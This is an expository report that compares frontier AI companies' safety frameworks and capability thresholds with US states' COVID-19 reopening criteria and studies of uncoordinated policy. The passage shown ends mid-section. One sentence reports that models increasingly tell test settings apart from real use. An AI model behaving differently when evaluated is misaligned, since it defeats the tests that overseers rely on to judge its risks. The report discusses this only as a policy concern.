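# Different danger thresholds at frontier AI companies, judged by the record of pandemic reopening

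## What are gating criteria, and how do AI companies use them?

A gating criterion is a condition that must be met before a restricted activity can go ahead. In the spring of 2020, governments used such criteria to decide when to reopen the shops, schools and restaurants they had closed to slow COVID-19. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use such criteria too. A dozen have published rules for deciding when a model is dangerous and what they must do before they train or release it.

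During the pandemic, states each wrote their own rules for a danger that crossed their borders, and AI companies are in a similar position. A person infected in one state could carry the virus into the next, and a model that one company releases can harm people who have never dealt with that company. Researchers could later measure the effects of the states' rules, but nobody has comparable measurements for AI. This report therefore looks at the reopening record, though the two cases may differ in important ways.

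In an invented but typical reopening rule, a state lets restaurants open their dining rooms once the share of coronavirus tests that come back positive has stayed under 5 percent for fourteen days. The rule has five parts. The hazard is the harm the rule exists to prevent, here a surge of infections that fills the hospitals. The indicator is the quantity or test result that officials look at, here the share of positive tests. The cut-off is the value of the indicator at which the decision changes. The required response is what someone must do on either side of the cut-off, here keep the dining rooms shut or allow them to open. The verifier is whoever decides whether the indicator has crossed the cut-off and whether people have carried out the response, here the state health department.

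Two states can set the same threshold and still run different policies if they calculate the number differently. Suppose both use a 5 percent threshold for test positivity, but only one counts repeat tests of the same person. Restaurants could then open in one state and stay closed in the other, even if the epidemic were the same in both.

### Frontier models and safety frameworks

"Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable AI of the day. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AI companies signed, defines frontier AI as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced such systems in existence. Under that definition, the threshold rises as AI improves. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law, sets a fixed threshold instead. It covers models built for general use with more than 10^26 arithmetic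 operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Training a model produces its weights, a very large collection of numbers that determines how the model responds. Weights are easy to copy, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's supervision, retrain it and remove its safety features. For this reason, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat a model with openly published weights as potentially more dangerous than the same model available only through a company's website.

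A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a company sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. When a company finds a dangerous capability, it mostly responds by adding safeguards, which are measures to reduce the risk. Some safeguards apply to how people use the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring conversations or restricting access to vetted customers. Others protect the model's weights from theft.

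The cut-off in such a framework could take several forms, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the trade-off between them in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. A limit on training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may not. A limit on risk, stated as the probability and size of a harm, is closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators use such limits, but they have long records of failures to work from, which AI developers lack. Most companies have therefore settled on capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a model could enable severe harm.

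Many capability thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model's help than with a stated baseline of other tools. Researchers can measure it by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 trial of this design at RAND, a research institute, in which teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The trial found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

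An uplift figure is hard to interpret without its baseline. According to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. For one of its thresholds, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A new model may add little compared with a 2023 chatbot but a great deal compared with a 2021 search engine.

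### One AI rule in five parts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a rule on "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. This rule can be compared with the restaurant rule.

| Part | Restaurant rule | Anthropic's rule on known chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A surge of infections that fills the hospitals | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
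| Indicator | Share of tests that come back positive | Evaluations that Anthropic chooses; the policy names none |
| Cut-off | Under 5 percent for fourteen days | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| Required response | Dining rooms stay shut until the share falls | Filters on dangerous exchanges, controls on access, continual attempts to break the filters, security measures |
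| Verifier | State health department | Anthropic, with outside review of some of its risk reports |

The indicator is the least detailed entry in the right-hand column. Anthropic writes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so the cut-off is described in words, without a number. Two competent biologists could therefore disagree about whether a model's help is significant, whereas a restaurant owner and a health officer can read the same 5 percent off a chart.

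The two systems also have opposite defaults. Dining rooms stay shut until the indicator meets its target, so an unclear reading keeps them shut. An AI company may release a model unless tests show that it has crossed the cut-off, and even then may release it if the safeguards are good enough. An unclear test result could therefore lead to a dangerous model being released with ordinary protections, unless the company treats doubt as a crossing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that multiple companies did so in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons. That choice was sensible, and it was mostly up to the companies.

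Anthropic acts as its own verifier, since it wrote the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results. Outsiders have gained some say. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help govern the company, can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But the company can still change the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month limit, and it lengthened the limit to six months. It argued that a tight schedule leads to rushed and worse tests. That may well be right, and the disclosure was voluntary, but it is unusual for the party that missed a deadline to reset it.

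### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, developed the idea in 2023 in consultation with several parties. Anthropic put the first company policy into effect on 19 September that year, and a week later METR published its own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to METR, a good policy covers limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These map fairly closely onto the parts of a gating criterion: the limits supply the hazard and the cut-off, evaluation supplies the indicator, protections and response make up the required response, and accountability is the verifier's job.

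METR illustrated the logic with biological weapons. If a model could help make them, its developer would need to ensure that no user could get that help from it and that nobody could steal the weights. If the developer could not prevent such misuse, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

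METR described voluntary policies as a first step that cautious companies could take on their own and as practice for later regulation, but did not expect them to be enough. Different developers would try different rules, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and lawmakers would then have tested methods to draw on.

The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds in it at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Each also promised not to develop or deploy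 a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. They also agreed to take input on the thresholds from trusted actors such as their home governments, but each company would still set its own. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations had agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds.

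Four more companies signed later. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Six had published nothing of the kind, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

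The count was still twelve in March 2026, according to the revised version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five of the companies had published fuller versions of their frameworks by July, as American and European legal deadlines approached, though some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

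The law has also begun to require these frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and comply with a framework, but largely lets each company decide what goes into it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as designed to trust companies to devise their own risk management while equipping public bodies to check their claims.

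### Common rules, part by part

Each company thus fills in the five parts for itself. What is lost, and what is gained, by having no common version?

The frameworks have similar outlines. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, conditions for halting development in eight and some form of accountability in all of them. But their contents differ, and Anterola and colleagues argue that this puts pressure on companies to loosen their rules. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company with a looser rule can then move faster than a competitor with a strict one while claiming much the same commitments.

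Anthropic made a related argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

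One argument against a common rule is that nobody yet knows which rules are right. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. A company can at least correct its own policy quickly. By December 2026, Anthropic was on the ninth version of its policy, and five of those versions were from that year. A common rule would also spread its mistakes, because if every company relied on one test and the test missed something, all of them would be wrong at once. This is a practical concern, since models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues.

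*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median. Either side could use this figure, because separate rule-writing has produced good ideas but the companies have been slow to copy them from one another.

Harmonization here means making some or all parts of a gating criterion the same for every actor. A common floor is looser, since it sets a minimum that all must meet but leaves each free to be stricter. The proposal from Anterola and colleagues combines the two. Every actor would use the same indicator, measured in the same way, with a minimum cut-off that each could make stricter.

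Companies can also share some parts of a gating criterion and set others themselves. SB 53 comes close to harmonizing the hazard, since it defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, but each company picks its own capability thresholds. Similarly, a shared verifier could audit each company against its own framework. Full harmonization would mean that every company used the same hazard, test, cut-off, response and judge.

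Agreement on only one part of a gating criterion can be of little use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their lower biological thresholds in similar terms, but Anterola and colleagues consider only the wording similar, because the companies share no test for whether a model meets the description. A shared indicator is useful even where the cut-offs differ, because outsiders can see which company is stricter. American states had the same problem in April 2020, when the White House gave them all one list of reopening criteria and let each governor decide how to apply it.

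## What criteria did governments set for reopening, and did they follow them?

The White House published its criteria for reopening on 16 April 2020, when all but eight states had ordered residents to stay at home. Governors had issued those orders and would decide when to lift them, so the federal criteria were only advice. But President Trump introduced them as "clear scientific metrics and benchmarks" that a state had to meet before each step.

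### The federal list

The White House's *Opening Up America Again* had three groups of criteria, and a state or region needed to satisfy all three before it began to reopen.

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | A "downward trajectory" of influenza-like illness within a 14-day period AND a downward trajectory of COVID-like illness within a 14-day period |
| Cases | A downward trajectory of documented cases within a 14-day period OR a downward trajectory of positive tests as a share of all tests within a 14-day period, with the volume of testing flat or rising |
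| Hospitals | Hospitals can treat all patients without crisis care AND have a robust testing program for at-risk health workers |

Influenza-like illness means a fever with a cough or a sore throat. Clinics and emergency departments can count cases without waiting for a coronavirus test, which made the measure useful while tests were scarce. But the count also includes ordinary flu, which tends to fade in spring whether or not coronavirus cases are falling. Crisis care is the reduced standard of treatment hospitals use when they run short of beds, staff or equipment.

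Because of the "or" in the middle row, a state with rising case counts could still pass if its test positivity was falling. A fact sheet issued the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Is Beginning the Next Phase In Our Fight* (2020), gave an even looser version that required only falling symptoms or falling positive tests.

A state that met the criteria entered Phase One, in which restaurants, cinemas and gyms could open with strict distancing while schools and bars stayed shut. It had to meet the criteria again, with no sign of a rebound, before it opened schools and bars, and a third time before workplaces returned to full staffing. Meeting them three times, for 14 days each, would take at least six weeks.

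The White House was much vaguer about how to tell whether a state had met the criteria. It gave no formula for a downward trajectory and no level that cases had to fall to, and it put no agency in charge of checking. It also accepted that officials might need to "tailor the application of these criteria to local circumstances", county by county if the governor preferred. This flexibility had a good reason, because a rural county with no cases cannot show a decline. But without a formula, it also let each governor decide what counted as meeting the criteria.

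In May, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, filled some of the gaps. At first the CDC (2020) set numbers only for the hospital criteria. To enter Phase One, a state needed fewer than 80 percent of its hospital beds full and fewer than 20 percent of its tests positive. For Phase Three, the limits were 70 and 10 percent. A later version added an appendix on how to calculate a trend, but 27 states had already loosened their restrictions by 4 May, according to *Lifting Social Distancing Measures in America* by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

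### What the states wrote

Many states drew up their own criteria. The National Governors Association's *Summary of Public Health Criteria in Reopening Plans* (2020) covers forty states up to 9 June and omits those whose plans only gave guidance to businesses. Georgia, Nebraska and Alabama are among the ten missing states. Alabama had announced no phased plan by late May, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's memo *Response to COVID-19* (2020).

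The association lists no gating criteria for seven of the forty: Alaska, Colorado, Hawaii, Missouri, Montana, Ohio and Texas. These states listed only goals, such as more testing or more protective equipment. Among the other 33, a few, including Florida, Delaware and Oregon, kept close to the federal wording. Others chose different indicators and set numerical cut-offs.

| State | Indicator | Cut-off for reopening |
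|---|---|---|
| New York, by region | Free hospital and intensive care beds; contact tracers | 30 percent of each kind of bed free; 30 tracers per 100,000 people |
| Illinois, by region | Positivity | 20 percent or less, and up by no more than 10 percentage points in 14 days |
| West Virginia | Positivity since the epidemic began | Below 3 percent for three days in a row |
| New Mexico | Transmission rate | 1.15 or less |
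| Pennsylvania | New confirmed cases | Fewer than 50 per 100,000 people in 14 days |
| Rhode Island | New hospital admissions | Consistently 30 or fewer a day |
| Idaho | Emergency department visits; spare equipment | Falling, or fewer than 20 visits a day; 50 ventilators and 50 intensive care beds free |

Some of these cut-offs would let a state reopen while its epidemic was growing. New Mexico's transmission rate is the average number of people each infected person infects. At 1.15, each round of infections is 15 percent larger than the last, and cases double in five rounds. In Illinois, a region whose positivity rose from 9 to 19 percent in two weeks could still pass on that indicator, according to the plan's wording as reproduced by the radio station WCCQ. Neither state could have passed the federal test on those trends alone. Both had other conditions, however, and officials there may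 have cared more about whether hospitals could cope than about whether infections were falling.

Idaho used absolute counts, such as fifty spare intensive care beds. These suit a small population, where an outbreak in one family can reverse a downward trend. Fifty spare beds would have meant little in New York City.

The choice of indicator also affected whether more testing made it easier to reopen. Pennsylvania counted confirmed cases, so a county that tested fewer people would find fewer cases and qualify more easily. Illinois used the share of tests that came back positive, which a region could lower by testing more healthy people.

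Rhode Island was unusual in setting different thresholds for reopening and for closing again. It would reopen at 30 or fewer new admissions a day and consider new restrictions at 50 or more, a gap that kept small changes from forcing a reversal. For sixteen of the forty states, the association lists no criteria for bringing restrictions back. Few of its entries name a separate person or body to check that conditions were met, though Oklahoma's health secretary had to confirm this, and each New York region had to appoint a body to monitor its figures.

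Nineteen states each joined one of three regional pacts, but members of the same pact had different criteria. In the Northeast, Pennsylvania relied on cases, New York on hospital figures and Delaware on criteria close to the federal list. The CDC advised states to coordinate with their neighbours, because an area with more infections could reintroduce the virus to one that had brought it under control.

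### Who met the federal criteria?

No federal agency published a judgment on whether states had met the criteria, so journalists and researchers made their own. The Associated Press's *AP analysis* (Smith, Forster and Cassidy, 2020) used counts of tests and confirmed cases compiled by Johns Hopkins University, with a seven-day rolling average to smooth out daily variation in test reporting. It reported on 7 May that 17 states did not appear to have had a 14-day decline in either new cases or infection rates. Many of the 17 had begun to reopen or were about to, including Alabama, Kentucky, Maine, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah.

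The 17 had missed the benchmark even though the "or" allowed a choice of indicators. Georgia, which had the most aggressive reopening schedule in the country, passed because its positivity had dropped, although cases and deaths had not declined steadily. Smith and colleagues also noted nearly 600 further deaths in Georgia since the governor had loosened restrictions. Those deaths are weak evidence about the decision, because Georgia had begun to reopen less than two weeks earlier and most people who died in that time would have caught the virus before then.

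KFF worked from the same federal criteria but reached quite different results. Of the 27 states that had started to reopen, only nine passed its test, which required falling cases, falling test positivity and a positivity rate below 10 percent. This was stricter than the Associated Press's test, yet Alabama, Missouri and Oklahoma passed it. Timing may explain the difference, because KFF compared 13 April with 27 April, while the Associated Press published its analysis on 7 May.

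According to *Our Criteria & Sources*, from the independent tracking site COVID Exit Strategy, the White House had not identified any data sources or measures for reopening, so the site's team had to choose them. Every state failed in early May on a pass-or-fail basis, and the team added a yellow rating for states that came close.

The investigative newsroom ProPublica turned the federal guidelines into five measures, and The National Memo's *Only One State Has Met Federal Criteria For Reopening* reported that only Illinois met all of them. Alabama, Alaska and West Virginia met one each, though KFF had rated all three states as passing. In KFF's figures, the share of tests that came back positive was 0.4 percent in Alaska and 1.1 percent in West Virginia. A state with so few infections can fail a test for decline without being in much danger, because it has little room to improve. The CDC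 later allowed for this by letting a state pass if it had fewer than 10 cases per 100,000 people over two weeks.

When the Reuters reporters Canipe and Shumaker asked the CDC for comment, it referred them to the White House coronavirus task force. A White House representative did not answer questions about how many states had met the guidelines. Asked about states reopening without meeting the benchmarks, Trump said of the governors, "We rely on them. We trust them."

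### One set of figures, two verdicts

The phrase "downward trajectory" caused part of the disagreement. Suppose a state reports these new cases over 14 days (the numbers are invented):

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120 | 100 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 100 | 105 | 100 | 98 | 95 | 90 | 84 |

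The CDC would start with a three-day average and fit a smooth curve to it. A state passes if the figure is lower at the end of the 14 days than at the beginning, even if cases rise for a few days in between. Without the curve, the three-day average falls from about 102 at the start to about 90 at the end and rises for only three days in a row, so the state passes.

An official who compares weekly averages would instead find that the state fails, because average daily cases rose 13 percent, from 85 in the first week to 96 in the second. The state would also fail if "downward" meant that cases had to fall every day.

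The jump on day 8 could be the start of a new outbreak, or a laboratory could have sent in a week of late results at once. Either calculation is therefore reasonable, and an official who wants to reopen can choose the CDC's method while a more cautious one compares weeks.

The CDC's definition also let a state count a rise of exactly five days as either part of a decline or a rebound. It allowed cases to rise for "no more than 5 consecutive days" during a decline, but it defined five consecutive days of increase as a rebound, which meant starting the 14 days again.

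Reporting delays could also make cases appear to be falling when they were not. The CDC found that it typically received a case report 8 to 10 days after the person's symptoms began. A chart of cases by the day symptoms began will therefore nearly always show a fall at the end, because many of the latest patients are not yet in the data. The CDC suggested leaving out as much as the last week for this reason.

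### How testing distorted the figures

Nebraska's governor, Pete Ricketts, objected to any use of case counts. He argued that new cases were a poor indicator because they would increase as the state tested more people. He was right in general, since a state that doubles its testing will usually find more cases even if the number of infected people stays the same.

But more testing does not explain much of the rise in Nebraska's cases. According to KFF, the state's daily cases rose by 441 percent between 13 and 27 April, while its weekly tests rose by 57 percent over nearly the same period. The share of tests that came back positive more than doubled, to 22 percent. If Nebraska had simply been testing more while infections held steady, that share would probably have fallen.

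Ricketts also compared the lockdown to a speed limit of five miles an hour, which would prevent nearly all deaths on the interstate but nobody would accept. That is an argument about how much risk is worth taking, and better data could not have settled it. Jeff Burton, who led Utah's response, instead defended the state by pointing out that work on its colour-coded plan had begun before the federal guidelines existed.

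Many governors preferred positivity to case counts, and Ricketts's objection seems to favour it. But positivity depends on who gets tested, so wider testing can lower it even as infections rise. Early in the epidemic, states mostly tested their sickest residents. Suppose a state tests 1,000 seriously ill people and 200 are positive, a rate of 20 percent. Two weeks later it tests another 1,000 seriously ill people, of whom 250 are positive, and it now has enough kits to test 1,000 people with mild symptoms or none, of whom 30 are positive. Positivity has fallen to 280 out of 2,000, or 14 percent, and the volume of testing has grown, so the state meets the federal criterion even though the infection rate among the seriously ill has risen by a quarter.

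The CDC recognised this problem and, in its appendix, advised states to use positivity only when testing per person was stable, although the federal criterion explicitly accepted a rising number of tests. It also recommended looking at hospital admissions, which depend less on how widely a state tests. In State of Maine's *COVID-19* (2020), Maine dropped the positivity option and proposed a criterion that required both cases and newly hospitalised patients to fall.

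Positivity also depends on which tests are counted. A viral test detects a current infection. An antibody test detects signs of a past one, and laboratories can use it on anyone, so a smaller share of its results are usually positive. In May 2020, The Atlantic's *How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?* (2020) reported that the CDC was combining the two kinds of result in its national figures. Pennsylvania, Texas, Georgia and Vermont were doing the same. The Miami radio station WLRN had first reported the CDC's practice, and the agency confirmed it to NPR (2020).

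Mixing antibody tests with viral tests made both halves of the positivity criterion easier to meet, because antibody tests increased the volume of testing and lowered the share of positives. The CDC added 630,205 tests on the day it broadened its count. About 8 percent of them were positive, compared with 15 percent of the viral tests it had reported until then. Ashish Jha, a professor of global health at Harvard, told The Atlantic that combining the two kinds of results had made both "uninterpretable".

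The effect of mixing antibody and viral test results depended on a state's reopening criteria. Pennsylvania mixed its negative results, but its cut-off used confirmed cases, so the error did not affect it. Georgia had passed the federal test on positivity, and nobody outside the state government could tell what its true rate was. Virginia separated its results after press coverage, and Maine soon did too. The CDC took several more weeks, and its error affected the figures for the whole country. In the same month, the CDC told states in its own appendix to leave antibody tests out when they used positivity to judge whether they were testing enough.

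### When states changed their own rules

Illinois kept to its plan. According to Capitol News Illinois, all four of its regions moved to the next phase after 14 days with test positivity below 20 percent and stable or declining hospitalisations. The 20 percent limit was lenient, but no higher than the CDC's limit for Phase One.

New York held some regions back and changed the rules for others. Greene County's *Governor’s NY Forward Reopening Plan* lists seven measures that each region had to meet, including a 14-day decline in hospitalisations and a 14-day decline in deaths. A region with few cases could instead show that, on a three-day average, its hospitals had never had a net increase of more than 15 patients a day or more than five deaths a day.

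The areas around Buffalo and Albany met neither version of the test and were ten days short of the 14-day decline, according to City & State's *Is it safe for Buffalo and Albany to reopen?*. Governor Andrew Cuomo then changed the measures so that, from Monday 18 May, the state counted hospitalisations and deaths only from 15 May instead of over the whole epidemic, Newsday reported. The "never" version therefore covered only a few days, and Buffalo reopened on Tuesday 19 May.

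The change may have done little harm. Robyn Gershon, an epidemiologist at New York University, told City & State that she was not concerned, because both regions had so few hospitalisations and deaths that the 14-day decline hardly mattered. The state also refused to let the harder-hit Mid-Hudson region reopen, though it had met five of the seven measures. Still, the governor changed the criteria while two regions were failing them. Anthropic later did something similar when it extended its own testing deadline after missing it.

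West Virginia went further. Governor Jim Justice replaced the state's original goal, a two-week decline in new cases, with a positivity rate below 3 percent for three days. The Associated Press (2020) reported that this rate was cumulative, meaning it included every test since the epidemic began. Clay Marsh, who led the state's response, defended the reopening by saying that enough of the state's trends were downward. But according to TribLive, he acknowledged that because the rate included tens of thousands of old tests, only a severe outbreak would push it high enough to pause the reopening.

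A cumulative positivity rate rises slowly during an outbreak. Suppose a state has done 60,000 tests and 1,200 were positive, a rate of 2 percent. An outbreak then begins, and 6 percent of the state's 1,000 daily tests are positive, twice the 3 percent ceiling. The cumulative rate is only 2.6 percent after ten days and reaches 3 percent on the twentieth day, so restaurants and shops can stay open until then.

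## What did uncoordinated reopening cost?

Researchers have estimated parts of what American states lost by reopening separately, such as how far one state's policy changed behaviour in another and how much hospital admissions rose after reopening. No study has put a single figure on the total.

A lack of coordination can also be wrongly blamed for harm. Suppose one state reopens its restaurants at 3 percent test positivity and its neighbour at 8 percent, and infections then rise in both. The mismatch could be the cause, if people from the stricter state drive across the border to eat. But 8 percent could also be too high for any state, in which case agreeing on it would have made things worse. Or the neighbour may have promised to wait for 3 percent and then opened at 8. A common cut-off would remove the mismatch, but it would address a lax threshold only if it were strict enough, and it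 would not stop a governor from ignoring it.

### How one state's order changed behaviour in another

*Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* (Holtz, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) used phone data to measure spillovers, the effects of one government's policy on people outside its jurisdiction. It covered 2,502 American counties from 1 March to 18 April 2020, when most stay-at-home orders came into force. SafeGraph, a location-data company, supplied records from about 22 million phones, and Facebook from 27 million. For each county and day, the study measured the share of phones that left home and the average number of places each phone visited.

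They also measured how closely each pair of counties was connected, using both the number of visits between them in January and February, before the lockdowns, and the number of Facebook friendships. These measures overlap, since more than half of the Facebook friends of people in an average county live within 50 miles.

Their main method was difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopt a policy with the change over the same days in places that have not. When they ignored spillovers, a county's own order appeared to cut the number of places people visited by 6.0 percent. When they allowed for the policies of nearby counties, the estimated effect of the county's own order fell to 4.0 percent, with a further drop of 2.3 percent if half of its neighbours, weighted by travel, also had orders. Part of the original 6.0 percent was therefore due to neighbours' orders.

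The estimated spillovers were more than twice as large when they took Facebook ties into account as when they were based on geography alone. If all the states tied to a given state through Facebook issued orders, people in that state would visit 13 percent fewer places, and 9.1 percent fewer phones would leave home. Holtz and colleagues calculated that orders in 36 percent of a state's peers reduced movement as much as the state's own order did. Those peers could be far away. Florida, for example, responded most to New York.

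Stay-at-home orders on only one side of a border also redirected some travel. When only one county in a pair had an order, travel from that county to the open one rose by 0.55 percent, while travel in the opposite direction fell by 1.2 percent. When both had orders, travel between them fell by 0.51 percent. The increase is tiny and barely statistically significant, but it is consistent with some people crossing the border to find open businesses. Brown's *The cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19* reports a larger figure from Sinan Aral, a co-author of the study, who said that Georgia had 13 percent more out-of-state visitors after it reopened ahead of other states.

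To find out whether people were copying their friends, the researchers used a second method, instrumental variables. It relies on something that changes behaviour in one place but has no direct effect in another, such as the weather. Suppose rain keeps people in Seattle at home. If their Facebook friends in Miami also go out less, even though the sky there is clear, they are probably copying their friends in Seattle. The researchers used weather in this way, along with national changes in visits to different industries, which affected some counties more than others.

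They estimated that when people in socially connected counties visited 3.0 percent fewer places, people in the home county visited 5.6 percent fewer. An effect that large is hard to accept, because if people everywhere changed their behaviour almost twice as much as their friends did, any small change would keep growing as it spread from county to county. The finding is good evidence that people influenced one another across state lines, but probably not a reliable measure of how much.

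The study has three further limits. Its data stop on 18 April, two days after the White House published its criteria and before most states had begun to reopen, so it measured the effects of adopting orders, not of lifting them. It also measured movement instead of infections, partly because the health data were poor. Finally, it did not control for local hospital admissions or deaths. Frightening news from a region's hospitals could have led several governors to issue orders and also kept people at home regardless of those orders, which would make the spillovers look larger than they were.

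### A model of two states

Holtz and colleagues then built a simple game to estimate what states lose when each acts alone. Each state wants to reduce movement by a target amount, *T*, and chooses how strict a policy, *p*, to impose. A fraction *z* of the other state's policy spills over. State 1 therefore achieves a reduction of *p₁ + z p₂*, and its utility, the score it tries to maximise, is

*U₁ = −(T₁ − p₁ − z p₂)² − c p₁*

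The squared term is the penalty for missing the target, and it grows quickly as the miss gets larger. The last term is the cost of the policy, which rises by *c* with each extra unit of strictness.

If the states do not coordinate, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can improve its own score by changing its policy alone. Each state tightens until the added burden of one more unit of strictness equals the gain from being closer to the target. In the equations, that happens when the reduction is *c*/2 short of the target, however large the spillover.

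Holtz and colleagues compare this outcome with the policies an imaginary planner would set to maximise the sum of the two scores. The planner also counts the benefit that each state's policy brings to the other, so it sets stricter policies, and both states fall short of their targets by only *c*/2 divided by (1 + *z*).

In the model, a strict state also has to compensate for a lax one. If the lax state loosens its policy by one unit, the strict state loses *z* units of help and has to tighten by that much to stay where it was. That extra strictness helps the lax state, which can then loosen further. The gap between their policies settles at the difference between their targets divided by (1 − *z*), so it becomes very large as *z* approaches 1.

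The table gives the policies that follow from these equations with the cost (*c* = 1) and targets (1.05 and 0.95) that Holtz and colleagues used in their illustration. They calculated spillovers by pairing each state with the state that influenced it most. The median spillover was 0.42 and the highest was 0.83.

| Spillover | Acting alone: strict state | Acting alone: lax state | Planner: strict state | Planner: lax state |
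|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 0.83 | 0.57 | −0.02 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

At the median spillover, both states free-ride, each imposing fewer restrictions than it would with no neighbour. At the highest spillover, the lax state drops its restrictions entirely (the negative number means it slightly encourages people to go out), and the strict state imposes more than it would need on its own. Each state loses the help it could have had from the other, and they achieve the same reductions as they would with no spillover.

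Holtz and colleagues stress that the two policies diverge, but the planner leaves the gap between them exactly as it was and makes both stricter. The combined loss from acting alone is

*(c²/2) × (z/(1 + z))²*

The targets do not appear in this formula, so two states with the same target lose as much as two with different targets. In this model, the loss comes from each state ignoring how its restrictions benefit the other. A common criterion would recover any of that loss only if it were stricter than the one each state would choose for itself.

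The study's best-known figure is that utility can be "up to 69%" lower when states fail to coordinate. Utility here is the modelled score defined above, not a count of lives, infections or money. Brown reported the figure as a fall in "total welfare", which sounds like a measured loss to society.

The 69 percent is also an extreme case, because it applies to the pair of states with the strongest spillover. For the median pair, the same formula gives about 18 percent. Both numbers come from a version of the formula that assumes restrictions are enormously costly. At such costs, both states in the model would choose negative restrictions, in effect paying people to go out, so the assumption is a strange one for judging lockdowns. With the cost used in the table, the pair with the strongest spillover loses about 11 percent. The model gives good reason to think that states with strong spillovers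 will do too little, but its percentages deserve little weight.

### Different timing and different cut-offs

*Exit strategies from lockdowns due to COVID-19*, a review of research on leaving lockdown, found that 76 percent of the studies it covered were epidemiological modelling exercises. Simulations cannot show what actually happened, but they let researchers change one thing at a time, which nobody could do with real governments.

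*Assessing the impact of coordinated COVID-19 exit strategies across Europe* (Ruktanonchai, Floyd and colleagues, 2020) simulated six months of the epidemic from 4 April 2020. It divided Europe into regions of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people and estimated travel between them from Google and Vodafone phone data. In one set of runs, a single country lifted its restrictions on 15 April while all the others kept theirs for at least four more weeks.

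The effect depended on which country lifted restrictions first. When France did, a second epidemic arrived 35 days sooner than if every country had lifted them together, measured by when a quarter of Europe's population had caught the virus. The virus spread from France to large cities across the continent, while from Germany it spread first to neighbouring countries. A small or poorly connected country lifting early made little difference. In those runs, the second epidemic came mostly from central Turkey, where the simulated restrictions were too weak to make infections fall.

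Poor coordination explains only part of the 35 days, because France also spent less time in lockdown. A second set of runs gave each country the same amount of lockdown and varied only the timing. Every country alternated between several weeks of lockdown and the same number of weeks without. In some runs all the countries locked down together, and in others a randomly chosen half did so at any one time.

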